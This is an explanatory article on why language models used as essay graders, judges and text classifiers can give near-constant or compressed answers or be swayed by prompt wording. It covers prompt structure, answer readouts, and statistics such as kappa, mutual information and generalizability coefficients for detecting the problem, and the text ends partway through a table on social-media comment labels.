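# Near-constant answers and prompt sensitivity in language models used as classifiers and raters

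## How a language model is used as a classifier or rater

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Most people know these models as chatbots, but they can also work as classifiers and raters. A classifier gives each text a label from a fixed list, such as "protest" or "not a protest", and a rater places each text on a numerical scale. Human coders used to do this work by hand, which was slow. With a language model, a researcher describes the task in ordinary language, attaches the texts one at a time and collects the answers.

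Educational researchers now use language models to grade essays. Social scientists use them to code news reports and business plans, then analyze the labels statistically as data. AI developers use "judge" models to compare the output of other models. All of these users treat the answers as measurements, which should depend on the thing being measured. But a model may give nearly the same score to every text, or keep giving the same answers after the researcher replaces the question with an irrelevant one. Researchers disagree about whether such answers show that the model has not understood the task, fail to reflect information the model has, or are reasonable in the circumstances.

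### The parts of a prompt

The prompt is the full input to the model. A made-up prompt for scoring one school essay could look like this:

> Judge how well the essay below supports its main claim. A 1 means no support, and a 5 means strong and relevant support.
>
> Essay: "School should start later. My brother falls asleep in his first class every day, and so do his friends. Doctors also think teenagers need more sleep."
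>
> Reply with one number: 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.

The opening paragraph is the instruction, which describes what the model should judge and how. The essay is the item, the thing to be judged. The last line gives the answer options. To score a thousand essays, a program sends this prompt a thousand times and changes only the essay. Since the answer options stay the same from item to item, they usually count as part of the instruction, but a researcher can vary them separately. For example, *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) changes only the rating scale in the prompt. The construct is the property that the rating should capture, in this case how well a claim is supported.

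In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) score 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. In the prompt, they told the model to act as an expert essay rater, gave it the essay and the official rubric with a description of each of six score levels, and asked for a whole number from 1 to 6 with a one-sentence reason. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) describe the general form of a prompt as five parts in sequence: a rubric, some context (which may include a role for the model), a question, the item and the permitted labels. Only the item should change between calls to the model.

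### How the answer is read

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the selection is; at temperature zero the model always selects the most probable token. A researcher must therefore choose a readout, which is the method for getting an answer from the model.

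One way to read a model's answer is to have a program search the generated text for a label or number. This works with any model, including those available only through a company's servers, but the search can fail when the model adds other text. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025), a guide to collecting word ratings from models, therefore recommends telling the model to answer with only a number, and checking the output anyway.

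The other readout compares the probabilities of the permitted answers, so it needs no search. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) did this for multiple-choice tasks in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They computed the probability the model gave each option as a continuation of the prompt and took the most likely one. An option with more tokens tends to have a lower total probability, so for most tasks they compared the likelihood per token. On a few datasets they got better results by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a bare cue such as "Answer:". This offsets the label prior, a model's preference for certain answer words before it is given any item.

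On a rating scale, the probabilities also allow a finer score than the generated answer. In an example from Conde and colleagues, a model rates how familiar the word "zucchini" is on a scale to 5, with probability 0.12 on a rating of 3, 0.45 on 4 and 0.43 on 5. The generated answer at temperature zero is 4, while the weighted average is 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.43 = 4.31. A second word with the same probabilities in reverse, 0.43 on 3 and 0.12 on 5, would also get a generated answer of 4, but its weighted average would be clearly lower, at 3.69.

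A program that reads a score from token probabilities has to find the score's position in the reply before it compares the alternatives, because the score may not come first. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) prints the raw record of a reply that begins with the word "Score" and gives the number 3 as its fourth token. At the first position, the model had put about 77% of its probability on "Score" and less than 0.1% on the digit.

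Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured what happens when a program reads a verdict from a model's first token even if the reply begins with something else. They showed judge models two responses to the same request and asked which was better, then swapped the order and asked again. A judge that attends to the responses should choose the same one both times. Three small Qwen3 models began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On 924 such pairs, the verdict read from the first token switched to the other response after the swap 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the model wrote out its reply. The first-token reading nearly always picked whichever response came first, so a large part of the judges' apparent indifference to content came from how the program read their verdicts. The evidence for this effect comes from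 one model family, because the other two families tested almost always began with a verdict. The study excluded frontier models that companies serve remotely, because they do not expose the necessary figures, so generated text may be the only output available from the strongest judges.

### Examples and training

The essay prompt above is zero-shot because it contains an instruction but no solved examples. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds several. Brown and colleagues established these terms, and their few-shot prompts typically contained 10 to 100 examples. None of these prompts changes the model's parameters. The examples affect the answer only because they are part of the text that the model continues.

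Examples can show a model where the ends of a scale lie better than an instruction can. When Conde and colleagues ask a model to rate the concreteness of a word from 1 to 5, their prompt lists "hope" as an example of a 1 and "blackbird" as an example of a 5. They warn that without such examples, a model may use too narrow a range, such as 2 to 4.

Training can also change how a model treats instructions. A model trained only to predict general text may follow a question with another question, as in a worksheet. Instruction tuning trains the model further on example requests with suitable answers, so that it carries out requests. Chatbots are instruction-tuned models. Prompt-based fine-tuning trains a model for one task. A researcher puts labelled examples of the task into the wording of a prompt and adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the right answer words.

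Much of the early evidence on whether models follow their instructions comes from one task, natural language inference. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, give this pair:

- Premise: "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet."
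- Hypothesis: "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq."

The hypothesis does not follow, so the right answer is "no". The task suits experiments on instructions because the sentence pair and its right answer can stay fixed while the text around them changes. Webson and Pavlick could ask whether the second sentence can be inferred from the first, whether it paraphrases the first, or whether the text is sports news, and score each "yes" or "no" against the same answer key.

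### Sensitivity to the item and to the instruction

A prompt has two parts that can change, and a model may respond to either one without responding to the other. Item-sensitivity is how far the output depends on which item the model receives; Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, contrasts it with dependence on the model's own prior preference among the answers. Instruction-sensitivity is how far the output changes when the instruction changes. Crossing them gives four kinds of rater:

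| | Answers change with the instruction | Answers do not change with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers differ between items** | It sorts the texts, and sorts them differently under a different rule | It sorts the texts in one way, whatever rule it receives |
| **Answers are the same for every item** | It gives all texts one label, and a new instruction switches them all to another | It gives every essay a 4, whatever the question |

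The mixed cases occur in practice. Webson and Pavlick found models that separated true inferences from false ones about as well under some misleading instructions as under proper ones, which puts them near the top right. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) report an example from the bottom left in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to label 600 short political claims as fake news or not, using competing published definitions of fake news, with a third label for texts that lack the information a definition requires. Under most of the prompts, Sonnet gave the same label to at least 98.8% of the claims. It labeled practically all of them as not fake news under one definition and practically all as indeterminate under another. Its labels under different definitions disagreed 61% of the time on average, the highest rate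 in the study. Anyone who saw only that figure might conclude that the model had carefully applied each definition to each claim.

A good rater should give the same answers when an instruction is reworded without changing its meaning, and different answers where a change in meaning calls for them. Mamaev and colleagues measure both on the same texts. Their "paraphrase floor" is the share of texts whose label changes between two wordings of one definition, and their "definition sensitivity" is the share whose label changes between two competing definitions. For example, one text describes about a dozen people outside a high school who want a school board member to resign. One protest dataset counts gatherings of three or more people, while another requires at least fifty. All three models in the study correctly included the event under the first definition and excluded it under the second.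 Over all the protest texts, Gemma 4 31B changed 5.6% of its labels after a paraphrase and 39.5% after a change of definition.

The second of those figures would be hard to interpret without the paraphrases. Camuffo and colleagues repeatedly showed a model the same two descriptions of a business and asked which was more likely to succeed. Asking which was better written changed the answers by about 13 percentage points, while asking which was the better idea barely changed them. But a version of the original question with its clauses rearranged differed from other phrasings by 8 to 28 points. A shift of about 13 points is therefore poor evidence that a model is responding to a change in meaning, because rearranging the clauses can produce a shift as large. The experiment used only one pair of descriptions, so its percentages may not apply to other material, and it cannot measure item-sensitivity.

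The literature uses "prompt sensitivity" for all of this. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) reserves the phrase for reactions to changes that preserve meaning, including spelling errors, and treats it as a defect. Webson and Pavlick instead criticize models for not being sensitive enough to what a prompt means. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which discusses psychological research on language models, lists reactions to punctuation and option labels under "prompt hypersensitivity". It also describes cases in which models fail after a small change to a story, such as making a closed container transparent. That edit changes the item, and may well change the right answer, because a character in the story can see into a transparent container. Whether sensitivity to the prompt is good or bad depends on which part changed and whether the right answer changed with it.

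### The rater that always gives 4

A rater that gives every essay 4 out of 5 will give the same scores if you repeat the request, rephrase the instruction, correct the students' spelling or shuffle the essays. It passes every test of stability, but its scores contain no information about which essay is better.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a judge that always gives the same verdict to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They hold the criterion fixed and edit the item being judged. Invariance is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that doesn't affect the construct, such as reformatting a scientific claim. Sensitivity is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that does affect it, such as deleting "may" from "may improve". A constant judge scores 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity. Neither probability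 limits the other, so testing invariance alone can't detect a constant judge.

A simple comparison with human scores will not reveal a near-constant rater if most items deserve similar marks. In the sample that Rangel and Davalos used, human raters gave 372 of the 1,000 essays a 3 and another 477 a 2 or a 4. A rater that gave every essay a 3 would match the human score exactly on 37% of the essays and come within one point on 85%. The 18 open-weight models matched exactly on 36% to 49% and came within one point on 82% to 95%. These models were not constant raters, since their scores had a median correlation of 0.53 with the human scores, but 97% of their scores were 2, 3 or 4. The agreement percentages alone would not have distinguished the weaker models from a rater that gave every essay a 3.

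Repeating the measurement does not solve the problem. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English at least three times each. One or two calls per essay were enough to get reproducible scores from a model, but on three of the four English essay sets the averaged scores were still less accurate than those of a second trained human. A grader that bunches scores in the middle does the most harm to students at the extremes, because it marks down the best writers and overlooks those who most need help. In research, the harm is harder to see. Mamaev and colleagues point out that if the labels barely change when the definition does, a study may be presenting the model's own notion of a protest or a terrorist act as the researcher's definition.

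## How to measure whether answers depend on the items

The quickest check on a set of labels is to count how often each one appears, which requires no answer key or further calls to the model. The modal share is the fraction of items that receive the model's most frequent answer, so a model that labels 988 of 1,000 news reports "not a protest" has a modal share of 98.8%. A high modal share alone does not show that the model is ignoring the items. If 95% of the reports have nothing to do with protests, a perfect classifier has a modal share of 95%, and a program that ignores the reports and answers "not a protest" at random 95% of the time has about the same. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at which items got which answers.

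### Labels with an answer key

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 reports describe protests, and a model answers "no" to all 1,000. Its accuracy is 95%, because it is correct on the other 950. A second model finds 40 of the 50 protests and wrongly flags 95 other reports. Its accuracy is only 89.5%, but anyone looking for protests would prefer it.

| | Always answers "no" | Finds 40 of 50 protests |
|---|---|---|
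| Modal share | 100% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 89.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.70 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.39 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on the positive items and its accuracy on the negative items. The constant model gets 0% of the protests right and 100% of the other reports, which averages to 50%. The other model gets 80% and 90%, which averages to 85%. With two classes, a constant model always scores 50%, whichever label it gives and however rare the other label is.

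*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends this measure for choosing judge models and derives it from Youden's J, which is the accuracy on positives plus the accuracy on negatives, minus 1. J matters when a researcher uses a model's labels to compare groups. Suppose protests make up 10% of the reports in one newspaper and 20% in another. The useful model above would flag 17% of the first newspaper's reports and 24% of the second's, so the true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7, which is 10 times the model's J of 0.70. A constant model has a J of 0, so its labels would show no gap between the newspapers.

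Cohen's kappa starts from the agreement between the model and the answer key and removes the part that would arise by chance. "Chance" here means that the model hands out its labels at the same overall rates but without regard to the items:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the constant model, observed and chance agreement are both 0.95, so kappa is 0. The useful model answers "no" to 86.5% of the reports, so its chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.865 + 0.05 × 0.135 = 0.829 and its kappa is (0.895 − 0.829) / (1 − 0.829) = 0.39. This kappa is low partly because protests are rare. If half the reports described protests and the model made errors at the same rates, kappa would rise to 0.70, while balanced accuracy would stay at 85%. When one class is much rarer than the other, a low kappa is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the items.

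All these measures are based on whether answers are correct, but answers can depend on the items and still be wrong. A model that answered "yes" whenever the correct answer was "no", and "no" whenever it was "yes", would have a balanced accuracy of 0%, although every answer would depend on the report. These measures also require an answer key, which researchers often lack.

### Labels without an answer key

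Mutual information measures how much knowing the item helps you predict the model's answer. It is calculated from entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits and is 0 if the answer is always the same and 1 if two answers are equally likely. Mutual information is the entropy of the answers across all items minus the average entropy of the answers to each item.

> mutual information = entropy of the answers over all items − average entropy of the answers to a single item

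A model can answer "no" 93% of the time, giving a modal share of 93%, whether or not its answers depend on the items. If it puts a 93% probability on "no" for every item, the entropy of its answers is 0.37 bits both overall and for each item, so the mutual information is 0. If it always answers "no" to 93% of the items and "yes" to the other 7%, the overall entropy is still 0.37 bits, but the entropy for each item is 0, so the mutual information is 0.37 bits.

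Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, used this quantity to choose between prompt templates. They measured the mutual information between the input and the model's output under each template and kept the template with the highest value. Across eight datasets, templates with high mutual information also tended to have high accuracy. With the largest model, the method closed 90% of the gap between the average template's accuracy and the best template's, without using any correct labels. This result applies to ordinary templates for those tasks, and high mutual information doesn't guarantee that the model is responding to the right feature of the item. For example, a model that sorted news reports by length could score well.

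Measuring the second entropy, that of the answers to a single item, requires either the probabilities of the possible answers or several calls per item. If a researcher calls the model once per item and records only the label, every item has one answer and an apparent entropy of 0. All variation in the answers then counts as information about the items, even if the model answered at random.

Some studies report only the overall entropy of the answers. *JudgeSense* (2026) scores judge models on how consistent their verdicts are when the instruction is reworded, a test that a constant judge passes. To address this, the paper also reports the entropy of each judge's answers on each task. The lowest value among 25 judges was 0.881 bits, on a task of choosing between two responses, where an even split would give 1 bit and a constant judge 0. This rules out a constant judge but not a random one,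 since a coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

A random judge would often disagree with itself on a second try. The marginal null is the agreement a model would show from its overall answer preferences alone, if it ignored the items. To calculate it, square the share of each answer and add the squares. Suppose a model ignores the items and picks one of two options 93% of the time. It will pick that option twice in a row with probability 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.865, and the other option twice with probability 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.005, so it will agree with itself about 87% of the time.

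Huynh applies this correction in a study based on a signalling game, subtracting the marginal null from the observed self-agreement and calling the remainder "excess". An earlier version of the diagnostic compared models with a uniform chooser, which picks each option equally often. With two options, a uniform chooser agrees with itself 50% of the time, and the model just described would easily exceed that. Measured against the marginal null, a model with the same preferences that agreed with itself 95% of the time would have an excess of 8 points out of a possible 13. The marginal null is much lower for a judge like the lowest-entropy one in *JudgeSense*. If that judge used only two answers, its entropy of 0.881 bits would correspond to a 70–30 split and a marginal null of 58%.

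The two answers in such a comparison should come from prompts that differ in some irrelevant detail. At temperature zero, a model will usually give the same answer to an identical prompt, whether or not that answer depends on the item. Huynh gave the models each item twice, with the options in a different order, so that a habit of choosing the first option would not be mistaken for a response to the item.

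### Splitting the variance of scores

On a rating scale, exact agreement ignores how far apart two scores are, even though a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is. Researchers therefore use the variance of the scores, which is the average squared distance from their mean, and split it by source. Scores can vary because the items differ, because one wording of the instruction produces higher scores than another, because a wording raises the scores of some items more than others, or because the model answers differently on a repeat run. The item variance share is the fraction of the total variance that comes from differences between items.

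In the made-up example below, three raters each score four items under three wordings of one instruction. Each cell lists the scores for items 1 to 4 in order.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 3 |
| Wording 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 2, 3 |
| Wording 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 4, 2, 3, 3 |
| Item variance | 0 | 3.11 | 0 |
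| Wording variance | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual variance | 0 | 0.083 | 1 |
| Item share | 0% | 97% | 0% |

Rater A's scores average 3.67 for every item. They vary only because the third wording lowers every item's score by one point, so the item share is 0.

Rater B's item averages are 1, 2.33, 4 and 5. The residual is what remains of each rating after subtracting its item's average and its wording's average. The squared deviations of the residuals add up to 0.5, and dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives a residual variance of 0.083. The variance of the four item averages is 3.14, which includes a third of the residual variance. Subtracting 0.083 / 3 leaves an item variance of 3.11. The same calculation for the wordings gives 0, so the item share is 3.11 / (3.11 + 0.083), or about 97%.

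Rater C shows why one wording is not enough. Each wording puts the items in a different order, and all four items average 3 across the wordings. The formula gives a slightly negative item variance, which researchers by convention replace with 0. Under any single wording, however, the scores run from 2 to 4, so a researcher who used only that wording would conclude that Rater C separates the items.

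With a single score in each cell, the residual combines the item-by-wording interaction with run-to-run variation. Rater B gave item 2 a 3 under the third wording, perhaps because that wording raises item 2's score in particular or because the model happened to sample a different number. Only repeat runs under the same wording can separate the two.

The item share also doesn't show how much the scores vary. A rater that gives 99 of 100 essays a 3 and the other a 4 under every wording has an item share of 100%, because all the variation in its scores comes from the items. Its modal share is 99%. A study of near-constant output therefore has to report the modal share or the item variance alongside the item share.

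### Several wordings, models and runs

Generalizability theory extends this calculation to any number of conditions. Researchers in educational testing developed it to find out how far a score from one examiner on one occasion would hold for other examiners and occasions. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies it to language models in a tutorial with simulated data. The imaginary items are 120 requests that learners of English write to a professor, asking for more time on an assignment. Three models rate how appropriate each request is, from 0 to 5, under four wordings of the same rubric, with five runs for each combination, which makes 7,200 ratings. Each rating is a sum:

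> score = overall mean + item + wording + model + item×wording + item×model + wording×model + item×wording×model + run

A term with one name shifts scores across the board: the wording term is positive for a wording that draws high scores for everything. A term such as item×model is the extra amount that one model gives to one item, after allowing for that model's general leniency and that item's general quality. The run term takes in whatever the others leave unexplained. Kishore's estimates of the variance of each term were:

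| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Wording | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Model | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Item × wording | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Item × model | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Wording × model | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Item × wording × model | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Run and unexplained | 0.108 | 6.7% |

The generalizability coefficient compares the item variance with everything that could change the order of the items. Let W, M and R stand for the numbers of wordings, models and runs that the researcher averages over. Then:

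> coefficient = item / (item + item×wording/W + item×model/M + item×wording×model/(W×M) + run/(W×M×R))

For one call to one model under one wording, every divisor is 1, so the coefficient is 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74. The dependability coefficient also counts as error any shift that moves all scores up or down together. It is 0.67 here, and is the appropriate figure when the level of a score matters, as with a pass mark.

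Most studies do an easier check, repeating the same prompt on the same model and comparing the results. In Kishore's data, Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between raters, was between 0.91 and 0.94 for these repeat runs, which looks excellent. If the wording and model never change, their specific effects on particular items repeat on every run, so the formula counts these effects as signal and gives 0.93 instead of 0.74: (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072) / 1.475 = 0.93. Five runs of one combination of wording and model raise the coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78, while four calls spread over two wordings and two models raise it to 0.88.

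Camuffo and colleagues therefore measure reliability across models, across wordings and across repeat runs separately. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, likewise treats the interaction between item and judge as an explicit source of error, along with choices such as temperature and scoring method that studies usually leave unexamined. Kishore's simulation can't show how much variance wording causes in current models, because its numbers come from the variances Kishore put into it.

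Kishore built a known fault into the simulation, so it can show which checks catch that fault. The simulated models, unlike the simulated human raters, gave extra credit for length. Scores averaged over four wordings and three models had a coefficient of 0.93, correlated 0.88 with the average human score, and met the usual benchmarks for automated scoring. None of these checks revealed the fault. It appeared only when Kishore compared the difference between model and human scores with length, which showed that the models gave an extra 0.23 points for each standard deviation of additional length. The bias had raised the coefficient, because length is a property of the item and all three models rewarded it. The item variance was 1.09 for the models and 0.87 for the human raters, and length accounted for part of the difference. A high item share therefore shows that scores depend on the items,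 but not which feature of the items they depend on.

If a model gives every item a 4 under every condition, all the variances are 0 and the coefficient is undefined, because it is 0 divided by 0. The model's correlation with human scores is undefined for the same reason. Software usually returns a missing value in these cases, so the most constant rater in a study can drop out of the results table unnoticed.

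### A low shared item share can mean disagreement

When several models rate the same items, the item variance covers only the differences between items that the models agree on. If one model scores four items 1, 2, 4, 5 and another scores them 5, 4, 2, 1, every item averages 3 and the shared item variance is 0, even though each model's scores range from 1 to 5. A low item share of the variance may therefore mean that each model gives nearly the same score to every item, that the models disagree about the order of the items, or that some models are much more lenient than others.

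In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from seven companies score 1,946 earnings calls, in which managers of large American firms answer questions from financial analysts. Every model received the same instructions at temperature zero and rated each call on 13 measures. These include sentiment (how positive the managers sound), uncertainty (how vague or hedged they are about the future) and integrity (how much they stress ethics and openness). Another measure, the specificity ratio, is the number of names, places, organizations, percentages, sums of money, dates and durations divided by the number of words.

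| Measure | Share from calls | Share from models | Remainder | Average rank correlation between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74% | 10% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Uncertainty | 21% | 62% | 17% | 0.64 |
| Integrity | 13% | 59% | 28% | 0.32 |
| Specificity ratio | 4% | 68% | 28% | 0.23 |
| Average of all 13 | 34% | 33% | 32% | 0.52 |

The share of variance from calls is the shared item share. The share from models reflects their general leniency, and the remainder includes differences in how each model scores particular calls. Uncertainty has a low shared item share mainly because some models give much higher scores than others. The models still rank the calls fairly similarly, and the average of all seven scores has a generalizability coefficient of 0.90.

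The counting rule produced the least agreement, though one would expect it to produce the most. The median number of specific expressions that a model found in a call ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. The models also had to state the length of the text, and their figures ranged from about a tenth of the true word count to more than twice it. When Boustanifar and Mansouri replaced these figures with the real word counts, the average correlation between models rose from 0.23 to 0.47. The item share of 4% thus came largely from misstated text lengths and different thresholds for what to count. It does not show that each model gave every call about the same score.

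Some output elsewhere in the study was nearly constant. On political risk, the models from Anthropic and Alibaba gave a score of exactly 0.00 to more than 99% of the calls, while the other five found some political risk in 12% to 42% of them. The instruction was to answer 0.00 if a text made no explicit reference to political risk, so many zeros were to be expected, but it also listed tariffs as an example. In a call by the retailer Best Buy, managers discussed tariffs at length. OpenAI's model gave the call 0.75. Alibaba's model mentioned the same discussion in its written reason and still gave 0.00. Boustanifar and Mansouri left both models' political risk scores out of their analysis because the scores carried no information about differences between firms, so the item share they report for political risk, 48%, describes only the other five models.

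The seven models were inexpensive, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and all are now old. Boustanifar and Mansouri repeated three of the measures on a sample of 250 calls, using September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google. The correlation between the two companies' models rose from 0.37 to 0.61 on the specificity ratio, but only from 0.91 to 0.92 on sentiment. The newer models were also much better at estimating the length of the text. The earlier disagreement on the counting rule was therefore partly due to the older models' weaker ability, though some disagreement remains.

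To find out whether a particular model gives near-constant answers, a researcher has to calculate that model's own item variance over several wordings or runs. The earnings-call study used one wording and one run, so it can separate what the models share from what they don't, but it can't show how much of a single model's variation would remain if the wording changed.

### Item response models

The calculations so far treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but the steps on a rating scale may not be equal. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) warn in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that treating ordered scores as evenly spaced numbers distorts comparisons in a way that more data cannot correct. Item response models, which come from school testing, avoid this assumption. In these models, each item has an underlying quality, and a rater scores the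 item by comparing this quality with a series of thresholds.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply one of these, the graded response model, to seven judge models. It gives the probability that an item of quality q receives a score of at least k:

> P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (q − bₖ)))

Here bₖ is the threshold for score k, the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving k or more. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply that probability rises near the threshold. Quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.

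Under the formula, two very different judges can give nearly constant scores. Suppose the first has a discrimination of 2, with thresholds at −3 for a score of at least 4 and +3 for a 5. It gives a 4 at least 98% of the time to items with a quality between −1 and +1. A second judge, with a discrimination of only 0.05 and thresholds at −90 and +90, also gives these items a 4 about 98% of the time, but it hardly responds to quality at all. The difference shows up on an item of exceptional quality, at +3, which the first judge gives a 5 half the time and the second about once in 80 tries. So a judge that gives a long run of 4s to similar essays may still respond to a much better one.

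The method's parameters are not comparable between judges that use different parts of the scale. Choi and colleagues compare a judge that uses every score from 1 to 5 with one that uses only 3, 4 and 5. The fit needs at least one item at each score, so it yields four thresholds for the first judge but only two for the second, with no estimate of where the second judge would put its thresholds for a 2 or a 3. Choi and colleagues therefore compare the estimated qualities of the items instead. These estimates don't show compression in the raw scores, because the method uses only the order of the scores and puts quality on a standard scale. A judge that gives three essays 3, 4 and 5 gets the same estimates as one that gives them 1, 3 and 5, so a judge can show high internal consistency without ever using the bottom of the scale.

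They also compare judges with human raters. For each rater, they take the typical quality of the items that got the highest score the rater used and subtract that of the items that got the lowest. Nearly all the judges had a wider gap than the humans, and on some image tasks it was about four times as wide. Choi and colleagues interpret a wide gap as insensitivity, because items have to differ more before the judge moves from one end of its range to the other.

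The many-facet Rasch model, which Katoch and colleagues use for scores, adds a term for each judge's severity, so that a text does not look worse because a strict judge scored it. The model has no separate discrimination parameter for each judge, so it is better suited to finding strict judges than judges who give nearly the same score to every text.

Choi and colleagues also use the graded response model to calculate a marginal reliability, the proportion of variance in the estimated qualities that reflects real differences rather than uncertainty in the estimates. They take a value below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that the value also depends on how much the judged texts differ. Choi and colleagues' own results partly support this objection. On whether a chatbot's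 reply was understandable, all seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53. The replies and the yes-or-no scale are a more plausible explanation for this than a shared incapacity. When they asked about naturalness on a five-point scale instead of a three-point one, GPT-4o's reliability rose from 0.57 to 0.95, although the model had not become more capable.

### How much variance is too little

Zhu's objection applies to every measure based on variance. Zhu wrote 210 short answers to 15 science questions by combining prepared sentences, so Zhu knew which of ten checklist claims each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked every claim as present or absent. Zhu computed the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which is high when an answer that contains one claim tends to contain the others too, so that total scores spread out. On the 180 answers with usable output, the coefficient was 0.522 for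 Haiku's markings and 0.523 for the correct ones. The coefficient therefore can't be used as a grade for Haiku, because a perfect judge would have scored almost the same.

In a simulation, Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.7%, the rate measured for Haiku, and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. The coefficient was 0.01 when all answers had the same expected number of claims and 0.68 when that number varied widely between answers. Zhu proposes computing each coefficient on the correct labels as well and printing the two values side by side.

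Errors can even raise such a coefficient. If Haiku's errors had been scattered at random, the coefficient would have averaged 0.47. But they were concentrated in certain questions and answers, and the calculation can't distinguish an error that a judge repeats throughout an answer from a real property of that answer.

Before concluding that a rater's answers vary too little, a researcher needs items known to differ on the quality being rated. Correct labels can show that items differ, or the researcher can create the difference, for example by removing the supporting evidence from a copy of an essay. Human ratings are the usual substitute, and they show how much variation to expect. In the essay study by Rangel and Davalos, 15% of the human scores fell outside the middle range of 2 to 4, compared with 3% of the models' scores.

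However, human scores contain noise that a model should not have to reproduce. In Kishore's simulated data, one human rater's scores had a variance of about 1.26 across the requests. Differences between requests that the human raters agreed on accounted for 0.87 of that, and the other 0.39 came from the one rater's individual reactions to requests or from error. A model with an item variance of 0.87 would look compressed next to the 1.26, although it varied as much as the shared human judgment did. The fair comparison is between item variances, which requires at least two human ratings for a good number of items.

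The number of items matters too. If a model gives a 4 to 60% of essays, there is about an 8% chance that it gives the first five all 4s. After 30 identical answers, the true rate of other answers could still be as high as 10%, and after about 300, the limit is 1%. Estimating a variance takes even more data than estimating a share. In the worked example, Rater B's item variance is 3.11, but with only four items, a standard 95% interval starts near 1 and extends far above what is possible on a five-point scale. With 120 items, Kishore's interval for the item variance is 0.85 to 1.46. The intervals for wording and model are far wider because there were only four wordings and three models. Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings.

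These figures assume that the items are unrelated. Zhu's 180 usable answers came from only 13 questions, and Zhu treated them as 13 groups because answers to the same question shared a checklist and often the same errors. With this grouping, the difference of 0.001 between Haiku's coefficient and the perfect one has a margin of error of about 0.07. Likewise, a thousand essays on one topic may provide less evidence about a rater than a few hundred on many topics.

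## Where near-constant and compressed ratings have been found

Few models give every item the same answer. More often, a model gives nearly all items the same label or uses only part of the rating scale. Using only part of the scale is called scale compression, or central tendency in psychology when the scores cluster near the middle. Both patterns are judged against human answers to the same items.

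### Labels that are nearly all "No"

In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 social media comments, most of them in Bengali. Each chatbot labeled a quarter of the comments, and all four labeled a shared sample of one fifth. They labeled each comment's topic and sentiment, whether it was hateful, and whether it was sarcastic. Over the whole dataset, the hate label was "No" for 95.4% of comments and the sarcasm label was "No" for 96.4%.

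Human annotators labeled 500 of the comments under the same guidelines, and they mostly answered "No" too, for 91% of comments on hate and 93% on sarcasm. A perfect classifier would therefore have a modal share above 90% on both questions. The difference lies in how many comments received the rarer labels:

| Of 500 comments, number labeled | Humans | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
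| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Positive or negative | 184 | 327 | 54 | 40 | 30 |
| With a topic other than "Other" | 209 | 331 | 73 | 110 | 59 |

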